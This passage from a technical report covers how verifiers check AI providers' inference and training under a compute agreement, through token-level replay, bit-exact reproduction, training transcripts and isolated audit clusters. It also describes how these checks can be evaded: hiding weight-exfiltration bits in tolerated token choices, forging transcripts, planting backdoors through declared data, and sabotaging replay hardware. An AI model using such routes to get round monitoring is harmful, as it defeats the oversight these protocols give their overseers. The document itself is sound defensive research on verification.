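If the verifier would have picked the same token, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose the verifier's total is 5.1 for "river", 5.0 for "stream" and −1.7 for "sandwich". If the recorded token is "stream", $\delta$ is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it is "sandwich", $\delta$ is 6.8, which is almost certainly too large to come from rounding.

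The verifier gives the model the prompt and the recorded answer together, and the model scores every position in one pass instead of generating the answer again token by token. Each prediction starts from the recorded text, so a different token choice at one position doesn't change the text used for later predictions. Scoring a text this way also typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating it.

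Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. For the honest answers, they varied the type of chip (A100 or H200), the number of chips sharing the model, and the inference program. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They then made one change at a time, compressing the weights to four bits each, storing the model's attention data in eight bits, using a different seed, or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

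The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each value is the chance that the method scores a random dishonest batch of tokens worse than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Undeclared change | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
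| Attention data stored in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

When the false-alarm rate had to stay below 1 per cent, the method did no better than chance at detecting the temperature change, even with 10,000 tokens. Even when the provider was honest, answers from A100 and H200 chips differed enough to hide the change. When the verifier used the same type of chip and set-up as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

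Sharing the seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, a verifier can still measure how surprising the recorded tokens are on average, but many different texts are equally surprising. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly compressed its model and then adjusted the temperature until the average surprise looked normal. Detection by average surprise fell nearly to chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

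They also tested the method on five companies that publicly offered Llama 3.1 8B. They requested the most likely token every time, so they did not need a seed. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the eight-bit version it advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra scored worse, probably in large part because they used an older template for the text around the customer's message. An auditor would need the exact template in the manifest to avoid mistaking an honest provider for a dishonest one.

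For an audit, the number of tokens matters as much as the final accuracy. The average answer is about 600 tokens long, according to usage data that Cankaya cites, so one answer is often enough to expose four-bit weights, but not eight-bit attention data. The verifier can combine several answers if the prover made the same change everywhere. But if only one record in 1,000 is false, combining it with honest ones mostly hides it. Judging answers one at a time avoids this, but at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate it would produce about 30 false alarms per day in an audit of 3,000 records.

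A variant called Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens. While answering, the provider also saves a compressed summary of the model's internal numbers, and the verifier compares it with a summary it computes itself. Two tokens are enough to detect four-bit weights. However, the summary cannot show how the provider chose the text. A provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and save a summary that matches the verifier's. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

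### How much an answer could hide

Wherever the verifier's tolerance allows either of two tokens, a malicious server can choose between them to send one bit to an accomplice who receives the answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much information a server could send this way.

They estimate how likely each token is to be an honest result, given the seed and ordinary rounding differences, and accept the tokens above a threshold. If $A_n$ is the set of acceptable tokens at position $n$, the answer can carry at most

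$$\sum_n\log_2|A_n|\ \text{bits}$$

without containing a token that the verifier would reject. An unchecked choice from 200,000 tokens can carry 17.6 bits. A choice between two carries one bit, and a position with only one acceptable token carries none. This limit holds however clever the code is, because it counts every choice the server has.

In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding allowed more than one token at about 2 per cent of positions. If each of those positions allowed two tokens, the choices could carry an average of 0.02 bits per token of output. An attacker might find prompts with many more such positions, which the researchers leave for future work.

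Their estimate of honest likelihood is imperfect and gave about 0.1 per cent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens the worst possible score. To reduce false alarms, they added a middle category for unlikely tokens that were still among the model's top choices before the noise (the top eight for their main result). Such a token can carry up to three bits, since $\log_2 8=3$. They set the threshold so that fewer than 0.5 per cent of tokens fell into this category.

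They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the verifier reduces the information a server could hide to less than 0.5 per cent. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a facility that sends out about a terabyte of text per day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

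The list of contributions gives the false-positive rate for this result as 1 in 10,000, but the abstract gives 1 in 100. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the design of the test suggests, about 6 per cent of honest 600-token answers would contain at least one false alarm at 1 in 10,000, and almost all would at 1 in 100.

The result also assumes that the records are complete, that the sample is unpredictable and that information can't leave another way, such as through the timing of messages. The seeds, like the salts, would have to come from the coin-flip protocol, or the server could choose seeds that encode a message. Even then, small leaks across billions of answers add up, so the parties would also need a limit for the whole facility.

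### Reproducing every bit

The alternative is to remove the tolerance and require the replay to give exactly the same result. Any difference in the tokens is then a failure and can no longer be excused as a rounding difference.

Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affects the results. An accelerator runs a model as a sequence of small programs called *kernels*, each of which performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. A *batch-invariant kernel* adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. To do this, it keeps one plan for dividing the work among the cores, even when a different plan would be faster. Only three operations in a typical language model need such kernels: matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales the numbers between layers. The others handle each number separately,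 so they have no sums to reorder.

When the lab repeated its test with such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, according to slides for a UNC Charlotte course. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another inference program, soon built on the lab's work.

Cankaya estimates that the lab's kernels reduce throughput by about 20 per cent, which would be a lot for a large service. But he also cites DeepSeek's April 2026 report on its V4 models, in which the company claims that its own batch-invariant kernels cause little slowdown overall and almost none when the model is generating text. If that holds for other models, slowdown will no longer be a serious objection to this approach.

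Cankaya argues that the prover doesn't need to change the kernels. Ordinary kernels already add numbers in a fixed order for any given batch size. If the prover logs the batch size, the verifier can use the same order.

He tested this with unmodified versions of vLLM and another common program, Hugging Face Transformers, on rented Nvidia chips, mostly with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. The results were bit-for-bit identical when he kept the model, input, chip type, software and the way the model was divided the same, except for the few compressed models whose software adds numbers in random order. Different cards of the same type gave identical results, as did the H100 and H200. Updating Nvidia's software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 per cent. The verifier would therefore need to keep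 old versions of the software for as long as it might open old records.

In all of the experiments, the number of other requests in the batch mattered, but their content did not. That would help privacy, because the replay could fill the other places in the batch with meaningless text instead of other customers' conversations. The result may not hold for every model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, the other requests can affect which part a token uses.

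### Replaying without the prover's chips

So far, bit-exact replay requires the same type of chip as the original run. A verifier might not have or trust that chip, so Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor (CPU).

The emulator copies the chip's behaviour at three levels. An A100, for example, adds products to a running total eight at a time and drops the digits that do not fit in a fixed window, so the emulator does the same. The chip uses built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya fed the chip every possible 32-bit input for one of these functions and stored the outputs in a four-gigabyte table. The emulator also has to add up the larger blocks in the right order, so he catalogued which kernel Nvidia's software chooses for each matrix size.

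He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers. On the A100, it reproduced every bit of a complete pass through the model for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. It also reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared in one attention block at 4,000 tokens. For the feed-forward block, the other main type, it matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The one remaining failure was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software selected a kernel whose inner workings are secret. The emulator got 37.9 per cent of the numbers wrong in one operation there.

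A second team, Badash and colleagues, has confirmed part of this. They fed specially chosen numbers to Nvidia's matrix circuits to work out the order of additions and the rounding inside them. Their CPU program then reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly for three generations of chips and three number formats, but they did not emulate whole models.

Emulation is slow, but an audit replays only a small sample. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests per day, each with 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, and a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. At two operations per weight, the replay takes

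$$2\times10^{11}\times3{,}200\times6{,}000\approx3.8\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}.$$

Three large server CPUs could do this in a day at 60 per cent of their peak speed. Cankaya thinks imitating the chip's rounding would multiply the work by at least ten, so the verifier would need about 30 CPUs. His high estimate assumes ten times as many requests, with 100,000 tokens in each. He puts that at about 275 CPUs before the tenfold increase for rounding, but at the same 60 per cent of peak speed it would take about 460, or 4,600 with the increase. That is more than the "tens to hundreds" he gives in the main text, but a state could still afford it.

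The 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64, and he treats them as separate draws. If the prover falsified whole batches at a time, the sample would count as only 50 draws. With 0.1 per cent of batches false, the chance of catching one would be about 5 per cent instead of 96 per cent. Drawing one answer from each of 3,200 batches would avoid this, but on real chips the verifier would have to do more work, because it would need to fill the rest of each batch to get the same rounding.

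These experiments did not test replay in a large commercial service. The emulator has run only a small model that uses all its weights for every token, while most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no operation that the emulator lacks, and he got repeatable results from several such models on real chips. But he does not report replaying the log of a live service with changing batch sizes, and his experiments cover only Nvidia's chips.

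*Speculative decoding* is another gap. Many services use a small model to guess several tokens ahead and a large model to accept or reject the guesses, which often makes answers two to three times faster. Karvonen and colleagues propose, but have not tested, logging whether each token was an accepted guess, a replacement or an extra token, so that a verifier could check it by the right rule.

### Choosing between them

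The table compares the two approaches. Some entries for bit-exact replay are inferred from how it works, because nobody has tested it against each of these changes.

| | Tolerance (Token-DiFR) | Bit-exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown for customers | None | None if the prover logs batch sizes; little to 20 per cent with batch-invariant kernels |
| What the prover must provide | Seeds, settings and its sampling method | The same, plus chip type, software versions and the division of the model; also batch sizes or new kernels |
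| Work for the verifier | One fast pass over each answer, on similar chips | A step-by-step rerun on the same type of chip, or a slower emulation |
| Another model | Should show within one answer | Fails at the first different token |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 tokens | Fails at the first different token |
| Attention data in 8 bits | About 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Fails at the first different token |
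| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand tokens on matching chips; can fail on mixed chips | Fails at the first different token |

Comparing tokens is a coarse test even when replay is bit-exact. After a small undeclared change, more than 95 per cent of tokens often stay the same. A 600-token answer could still contain up to 30 different tokens, and a single difference is enough to fail the test. If every token matches, the customer received exactly what the declared model would have written.

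To detect changes that don't affect the text, the verifier needs some of the model's internal numbers. The prover can hash just the numbers from the last layer at the last token, which depend on nearly everything the model calculated before. The bit-exact replay must then produce the same hash. Saving these numbers requires changing the service, because vLLM's public interface exposes only token probabilities.

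Allowing a tolerance is more practical for a first agreement. It works with existing services and across different chips, and it catches the substitutions that save a cheating provider the most money. Bit-exact replay would be better against a state that wants to smuggle out information, because the answer can no longer vary within a margin. The prover could still influence the answer slightly, since it controls the batch size and could add or drop a request to change the outcome of a near-tie. Exact results would also help with later methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which need a reproducible computation.

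### The machine and the number of runs

A successful replay proves that the declared model turns the declared input into the recorded answer, but not that the monitored chips did the work. All H100s give the same bits, and an emulator can produce them on a CPU, so a match can at most identify the type of chip. A prover could run the approved model on chips elsewhere and use the monitored ones for something else. The answers would then have to enter the facility before leaving it, and a complete set of taps should record that incoming traffic.

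A match also does not show how many times the computation ran. If two customers send the same request with the same seed, the prover can compute the answer once, send it twice and declare two computations. It can then use the time saved for undeclared work. The prover could also run a declared computation a second time for its own purposes and send out only one answer.

Rounding differences can reveal some undeclared work. If the prover secretly adds requests to a batch while the model is generating answers, the larger batch may change the values computed for the declared answers. A replay on the same type of chip, or an exact emulation, could detect this. When Cankaya tried to detect a false batch size on a different type of chip without emulation, the differences between the chips hid the effect. Batch-invariant kernels would remove the evidence, so he suggests that an agreement might require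 kernels whose results depend on batch size.

Other undeclared work leaves no such trace. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance*, an earlier post by Cankaya, reports that running separate streams of work on the same chip did not change the results. A prover could therefore run a hidden job beside the declared one, and every replay would still match.

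## Replaying declared training

To check a training run, the verifier needs a *training transcript*, which contains everything required to repeat the run:

- the training data, in the order in which the model processed it
- the code and its settings, such as the step size
- the random seeds, including the one that generated the starting weights
- the checkpoints, each with the running averages of past gradients that most training software keeps alongside the weights.

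The prover commits to the transcript with hashes. The verifier then picks a *segment*, the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. In the auditing environment, the computers load the earlier checkpoint $W_i$, train on the declared data for the next $k$ steps, and compare their result $\hat W_{i+k}$ with the later checkpoint. If training is exactly repeatable, the two have the same hash. Otherwise the verifier has to accept any result within some small distance $\epsilon$:

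$$\lVert \hat W_{i+k}-W_{i+k}\rVert<\epsilon.$$

Rounding differences cause more trouble when replaying training than when replaying inference, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences build up.

### Fingerprints from the chips

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of using transcripts to enforce an agreement. In his scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the work at random moments and copies the weights in the chip's memory. The prover stores the copy, and the firmware either keeps a hash of it on the chip or signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The moments have to be random, or the prover could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

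In a large run, each chip holds only a *shard* of the model, but a shard still contains millions or billions of numbers, so a different training run would almost never produce the same shard. For every shard hash, the prover must supply a transcript that leads to a model containing that shard.

A prover with unlimited access to its own chips could disable the firmware, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips on site or at a neutral location. They would check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Suppose a prover owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for a run of about $10^{25}$ operations. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and inspectors look back 30 days, one inspection finds evidence with probability

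$$\frac{314}{100{,}000}\times\left(1-e^{-3}\right)\approx 0.003.$$

Inspectors would then need to make 771 inspections per year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run. Finding a run the size of GPT-3, which needs only ten H100s for a year, would take about 24,300 inspections. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of $10^{25}$ operations in a world with ten million faster chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before the run passed the limit is not evidence of a violation.

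The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. The prover loads the transcript into a *trusted cluster*, a set of isolated computers that both sides trust. The cluster replays some segments, and can also search the data for forbidden content and test the finished model.

An audit based on network taps keeps the transcript, the hashes and the random replay. The taps replace the firmware, because rival states could hardly trust the same chip, and an auditing environment in which each side can rely on its own processors replaces the jointly trusted cluster. A registry of chips is still necessary to find hidden clusters. The change loses some evidence, because a snapshot shows that a particular chip held particular weights, whereas a frontend tap may record nothing during weeks of training. A gradient captured by a backend tap would be the closest substitute for the snapshot.

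### False transcripts

Shavit borrowed the replay of segments from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). Jia and colleagues designed the method to let a developer whose model had been stolen prove that it had trained the model, and to let a company that hires outside computers for part of its training check their work. The prover logs its checkpoints and the data it used at each step. The verifier replays some of the steps and accepts small differences. Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who had only the finished model would need to run the training backwards, which would take at least as much work as training it.

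Other researchers then produced false transcripts that passed, partly because the tolerance for rounding gave forgers some leeway. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, lists both robustness against forgery and scaling to large models as unsolved.

A state that has broken an agreement is also a more dangerous forger than a model thief. It has the true transcript to start from, and it might be willing to use twice the computing power of the original run to produce a false one. Shavit therefore set a stricter standard, under which even a forger with that much computing power should fail, but left open how to meet it.

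Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took up the problem by restricting which runs a verifier should accept. The prover has to derive its random seed from the data:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,r\big),$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_a$ are the pieces of training data and $r$ is a short number that lets the prover run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document changes them all, so a prover can't train first and then adjust the dataset until it explains the result. The rule also stops a prover from continuing a secret run and declaring its weights to be a random starting point.

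Their other tool is a quick test of every segment. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. If $L(d,W)$ is the error on document $d$ with weights $W$, and $\bar L(W)$ is the average error on unseen documents, the advantage is

$$M(d,W)=\bar L(W)-L(d,W).$$

For a typical document, $M$ peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it and then falls. If a prover invents a checkpoint, the peak is missing. Testing 1 per cent of the data adds about 1.3 per cent to the run's compute.

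Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and also examined public models with up to a billion weights. The test exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs, contained invented checkpoints or listed data that was not used in training. It could not detect undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy of the extra documents. But when the researchers added 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, and replay gave a different result. They concede that a modest addition to a few segments could escape all their tests.

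### Making training repeatable

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Different chips then usually agree, because their differences lie in the digits that the rounding discards. Occasionally a value falls so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and another down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice where necessary.

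With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed about 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, although the trainer had recorded tens or hundreds of millions.

The log for one GPT-2 step took up about 20 megabytes, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the model. But each step covered only 512 tokens, whereas Choi and colleagues used 491,520 tokens per step for a model of similar size. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, it would take up about 19 gigabytes per step, far more than the saved model. Srivastava and colleagues have also not adapted the method to training spread over many machines.

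*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. With its software, training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67 per cent longer than normal on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4. The software works with 32-bit numbers on a single chip, whereas large runs mostly use 16-bit numbers on thousands of chips.

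Verde itself is a procedure for settling disputes. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If their results differ, a referee asks each for the hashes of $N$ checkpoints and finds the first pair that disagree. Both companies replay the segment before it, saving $N$ finer checkpoints, and the search continues until it reaches a single training step. They then compare hashes for every operation within that step. The referee recomputes only the first operation that differs, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Besides the original job, each company has to repeat

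$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\cdots=\frac1{N-1}$$

of the run, or about 5 per cent for $N=20$ and 1 per cent for $N=100$.

Verde produces the correct result if at least one of the companies doing the same run is honest. An audit lacks this safeguard because only the prover has done the whole run, and a second run would double the cost. Verde could still be useful inside the auditing environment. If the prover's and the verifier's computers replayed the same segment and disagreed, the two sides would only need to settle the outcome of one operation.

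### Adding network records

A prover could also invent a complete set of hashes for a run that never happened. To address this, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, adds evidence from network taps. Before training, the prover publishes a hash covering the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. At every step, the prover's accelerators hash six intermediate tensors per layer, while the taps hash the traffic between servers. If an auditor later picks a step, the prover must produce numbers that match both sets of hashes. This design's final check is a zero-knowledge proof, but a replay could use the same records.

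Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. That is far less than the slowdown in Verde, which has to produce identical results on different types of chip. The slowdown may be greater for very large models, because when several accelerators share the work of each layer, the available repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 per cent.

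The taps miss traffic inside each server, and the traffic they do capture is hard to interpret. Nvidia's communication software arranges a gradient differently on the cable depending on its settings, and often sends partial sums. Engineers would have to agree on a fixed arrangement before an auditor could match the bytes on the cable with a tensor from the replay.

### What replay would cost

If 1 per cent of a run's segments are false, opening 300 at random is enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, as with other records. But replaying those 300 takes a hundred times as much computing if the run is divided into 1,000 segments rather than 100,000, because each segment then contains a hundred times as much of the training.

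The table applies this to a model with 405 billion weights, using Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate of ten million accelerator-hours on 16,384 H100s. The weights take up 810 gigabytes, and the running averages take up at least twice that. The disk price is the one Cankaya and colleagues used for inference records.

| | 1,000 segments | 100,000 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the run replayed for 300 openings | 30% | 0.3% |
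| Replay time on 256 accelerators | 16 months | 5 days |
| Time between checkpoints | 37 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Storage for all checkpoints | 2.4 petabytes | 243 petabytes |
| Price of the bare disks | €43,000 | €4.3 million |

Even the larger disk bill is only a few per cent of the cost of such a run, which published estimates put at $60 million to $120 million. It may be harder to save more than two terabytes every 22 seconds without slowing the training.

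Alternatively, the prover could hash all 100,000 checkpoints but store only every hundredth. When the verifier picked a segment, the prover would start from the last stored checkpoint and recompute the missing ones. To open 300 segments, it would have to repeat about 14 per cent of the run on its own machines, while the auditing environment would still replay only 0.3 per cent. This works only if training is exactly repeatable, since the recomputed checkpoints must match the original hashes.

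Short segments save less if the violation is concentrated. A prover might need to falsify only one segment, by replacing the declared model with weights from a secret run. The chance that a random draw finds that segment equals the share of segments opened, which is 30 per cent with long segments and 0.3 per cent with short ones. Verde's search can't help, because the verifier has no second run to compare with. But the verifier can measure how far the weights moved in every segment and replay the most suspicious ones as well as the random sample.

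Hardware faults can also make an honest prover fail a replay. Chips sometimes calculate a wrong value without reporting an error, and no replay will reproduce it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run of this size. Each fault spoils the replay of only one segment, because the next segment starts from a checkpoint that already includes the fault's effects. Short segments therefore also reduce false alarms. If 1,000 faults hit different segments out of 100,000, an honest prover would fail about three of the 300 replays. With only 1,000 segments, nearly two-thirds would contain at least one fault.

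### Reinforcement learning

Much of current models' training no longer uses a fixed dataset. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model produces its own training data during training, so the prover cannot commit to the data in advance. The precommitments that Shavit and Choi et al. propose do not cover this case.

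Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seed and sampling settings for each answer instead. The current weights then determine the answer, so an auditor can replay both the inference that produced it and the training that used it. If another model scores the answers, that model needs its own transcript. They recommend starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed test can score the answers.

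Many systems also generate answers on some accelerators while others update the weights. An answer may then come from weights that are several steps old, and the batch it joins depends on which machines finish first. Nobody can reproduce that timing, so the prover has to log which version of the weights produced each part of an answer and which batch the answer joined, and has to keep or regenerate the old versions. For the 405-billion-weight model, storing the weights from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. The log gives the prover some influence over the result, since the prover could drop answers it disliked and claim that they arrived too late.

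When a model uses outside tools such as web search during training, the same request may return a different result a month later. The auditing environment would therefore have to feed the model the response that the tap originally recorded. The record proves what entered the facility but not who wrote it, so an accomplice could run the outside service and supply text from a forbidden model.

### Runs across several sites

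A run that spans several data centres sends gradients over long-distance links, which different companies may control. The auditor could treat the sites as one cluster and recompute every site's gradients during replay. Taps at both ends of each link would hash the traffic, and the hashes from the two ends would have to match. But recording all the gradients of a very large model would be expensive, and a random sample would leave most of the traffic unchecked.

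If one of the sites has no taps, nobody can check where its gradients came from. They could come from undeclared data, and the replay at the monitored site would still match because it takes those gradients as an input. An agreement might have to exclude such runs or require every participating site to accept monitoring.

### Hidden properties of the data

A valid transcript shows that the declared data and code produce the declared weights, but not that the data is harmless. A small number of documents can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave differently when its input contains a certain phrase. If those documents are in the declared dataset, every segment will still replay perfectly. The auditing environment can search the data, but only for patterns that somebody thought to look for.

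The transcript also doesn't show how the training data was produced. A prover could train a forbidden model elsewhere, have it write millions of worked solutions, and declare them as ordinary training text. The model trained in the approved run would then acquire some of the forbidden model's abilities, even though the run's transcript was accurate. To rule this out, the verifier would need records of the computation that generated the text, or would have to test the finished model for abilities that the declared training does not explain.

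## Keeping opened records confidential during the check

Replay needs the opened record, the model weights and, for training, the data and code, all in readable form. The verifier has little reason to believe the verdict if the replay runs on the prover's computers, but running it on the verifier's computers gives them access to the secrets the prover wants to keep.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets a stricter standard for leaks from the auditing environment than for leaks from the monitored servers. A prover that smuggles a few bits per second past a tap gains little, because useful AI work needs much more output, but a leak that small from the auditing environment could still matter. However, the environment may fill only three server racks, so guards can watch it far more closely than a whole data centre.

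### Three clusters that must agree

The environment stands inside the prover's facility and has no network connection except the links described below. It contains at least three small clusters of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers. An audit would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it has chosen over a one-way fibre. The sending end has a laser but no detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover watches the fibre for light travelling in the wrong direction.
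2. The prover loads the matching records, the manifest entries and whatever else the replay needs. Each cluster receives an identical copy of both sides' input.
3. Each cluster hashes the records, reassembles the network packets into requests, answers and files, and checks these against the manifest.
4. Each cluster replays the declared computation and tests whether the agreement allows it.
5. The clusters compare their results. If they differ, nothing leaves.
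6. If they agree, the result leaves through a re-timing stage that belongs to the prover, like the one on the tap, and both sides receive the same message.

If the records follow the rules, the message only repeats the hashes the verifier asked about. If a record breaks the rules, the message can identify its hash, but it still contains none of the text.

The verifier's cluster cannot leak a line of a conversation through the result, because the prover's cluster would not produce the same line. The prover's cluster cannot turn a failure into a match either. But either cluster can block a result by disagreeing, so a prover facing a failed check might make its own cluster disagree. The parties therefore have to investigate disagreements rather than just rerun the check. With only two clusters, the results would not show which one was wrong, but a third should usually help settle that.

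This protection depends on the clusters not sharing a flaw. If all three used the same software library, one bug in it might compromise them all. Aircraft and railways have long used redundant computers that compare their outputs, but mostly to guard against accidental faults. SAFER PATH, a research design cited in *A system overview*, was meant to withstand sabotaged chips, but its prototype ran 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not test diverse hardware.

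How to install and power the clusters securely is still unsettled, as it is for the taps. *A system overview* also leaves open which device should feed in new code and instructions.

### The small comparer and the untrusted machine

Even a state that builds its own cluster may not be able to secure it fully, because AI accelerators and their software are too complex to check line by line. *A system overview* therefore divides each side's cluster in two. A small device, the *instructor*, holds the prover's claims, makes the comparison and controls what gets out. It could be an FPGA with logic simple enough for engineers to prove correct. The replay runs on a powerful machine, the *executor*, which nobody has to trust.

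The instructor sends the executor the model, the prompt and the settings, but withholds the claimed output. If the executor had that output and the prover had sabotaged it, it could return the recorded answer and pass the comparison. Without the answer, its only reliable way to produce a match is to run the declared model. Cankaya suggests in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the executor can even be the same make of machine as the prover's own servers, which would also reproduce their rounding.

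A device that guards a much larger one can be small. In a design called TrustGuard, a "sentry" rechecks an untrusted processor's work before any output leaves. According to *A system overview*, the FPGA prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. But TrustGuard assumes a single sentry that everyone trusts, and two rival states would need one each.

The instructor cannot withhold the output in every kind of replay. The fast method of Karvonen and colleagues scores the recorded answer in one pass, so the executor needs that answer. A sabotaged executor could then return scores that make any answer look right. The instructor would have to withhold something else, such as the internal numbers the prover saved, or use the slower token-by-token replay.

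The prover's custom code is another possible loophole, because it could make the executor ignore the declared weights and run a different model. The instructor can reject any code that lacks both sides' signatures, but somebody still has to review the code before signing it.

Withholding the output also does not improve secrecy, because the executor still holds the weights and the customer's text. The executor must therefore be as isolated as the rest of the cluster and able to send data out only through the instructor.

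### Other places to run the check

The parties could rely on a shared facility, a protected chip or an inspector instead. The table compares these options with the three clusters.

| Arrangement | What each side must trust | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters at the prover's site | Its own cluster, the optical parts and the physical guarding | The opened records and the weights |
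| Jointly verified data centre | One set of hardware and software that both sides have checked | Records and weights from every facility that sends them there |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and the physical security of the chip | Everything loaded into it, and the verifier could receive forged verdicts |
| Cleared human inspector | The inspector's loyalty and judgement | Whatever the inspector remembers or copies |
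| AI inspector | The model's judgement and the hardware it runs on | Its permitted answers, or everything it read if the hardware leaks |

Harack and colleagues combine special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a *mutually verified data centre*. Both sides would check this data centre, which would run the confidential computations. They also discuss putting it on neutral ground. They think rules for computing in data centres, which can't be verified today, could become verifiable with a few years of serious effort.

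A shared facility would give the parties fewer sites to guard, and so fewer places where secrets could leak. But the records, and probably the weights, would have to leave the prover's building. Both sides would also have to be satisfied that the same chips are safe, a problem the separate clusters are meant to avoid.

Companies already use trusted execution environments for a related task, the confidential testing of AI models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the research institute AVERI, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts and without access to the model's secrets. The prompts had to stay secret too because, as Google DeepMind (2026) explains, a model's score can be inflated if it has been exposed to the questions in advance. OpenMined's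 *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports an earlier pilot in which staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators signals from inside a model as well, through a controlled output path that limits how much information they can extract.

The Gemini tests ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on hardware run by the company whose model they were testing. That may be enough for a benchmark, but a rival state would have to believe that neither the chip's maker nor the maker's government had kept a backdoor.

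Cleared human inspectors would need no new technology to read the opened records. With 3,000 openings per day and answers of about 600 tokens, reading the answers at 250 words per minute would take roughly 90 hours, or a full day's work for about a dozen people. The inspectors could judge what the text was for, but they would still need a computer for the replay, and nobody could erase their memory of what they had read. *A system overview* proposes avoiding manual inspection where possible, because of confidentiality and scale.

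An AI inspector's memory can be erased after each session. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a language model that inspects private files inside a trusted execution environment. The model can look at every file. When the verifier asks it a question, a filter lets through only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so the verifier never receives an explanation.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

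Weapons laboratories have worked on a similar conflict since about 1990. An inspector can confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal design secrets. An *information barrier* is a device that makes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only a simple result.

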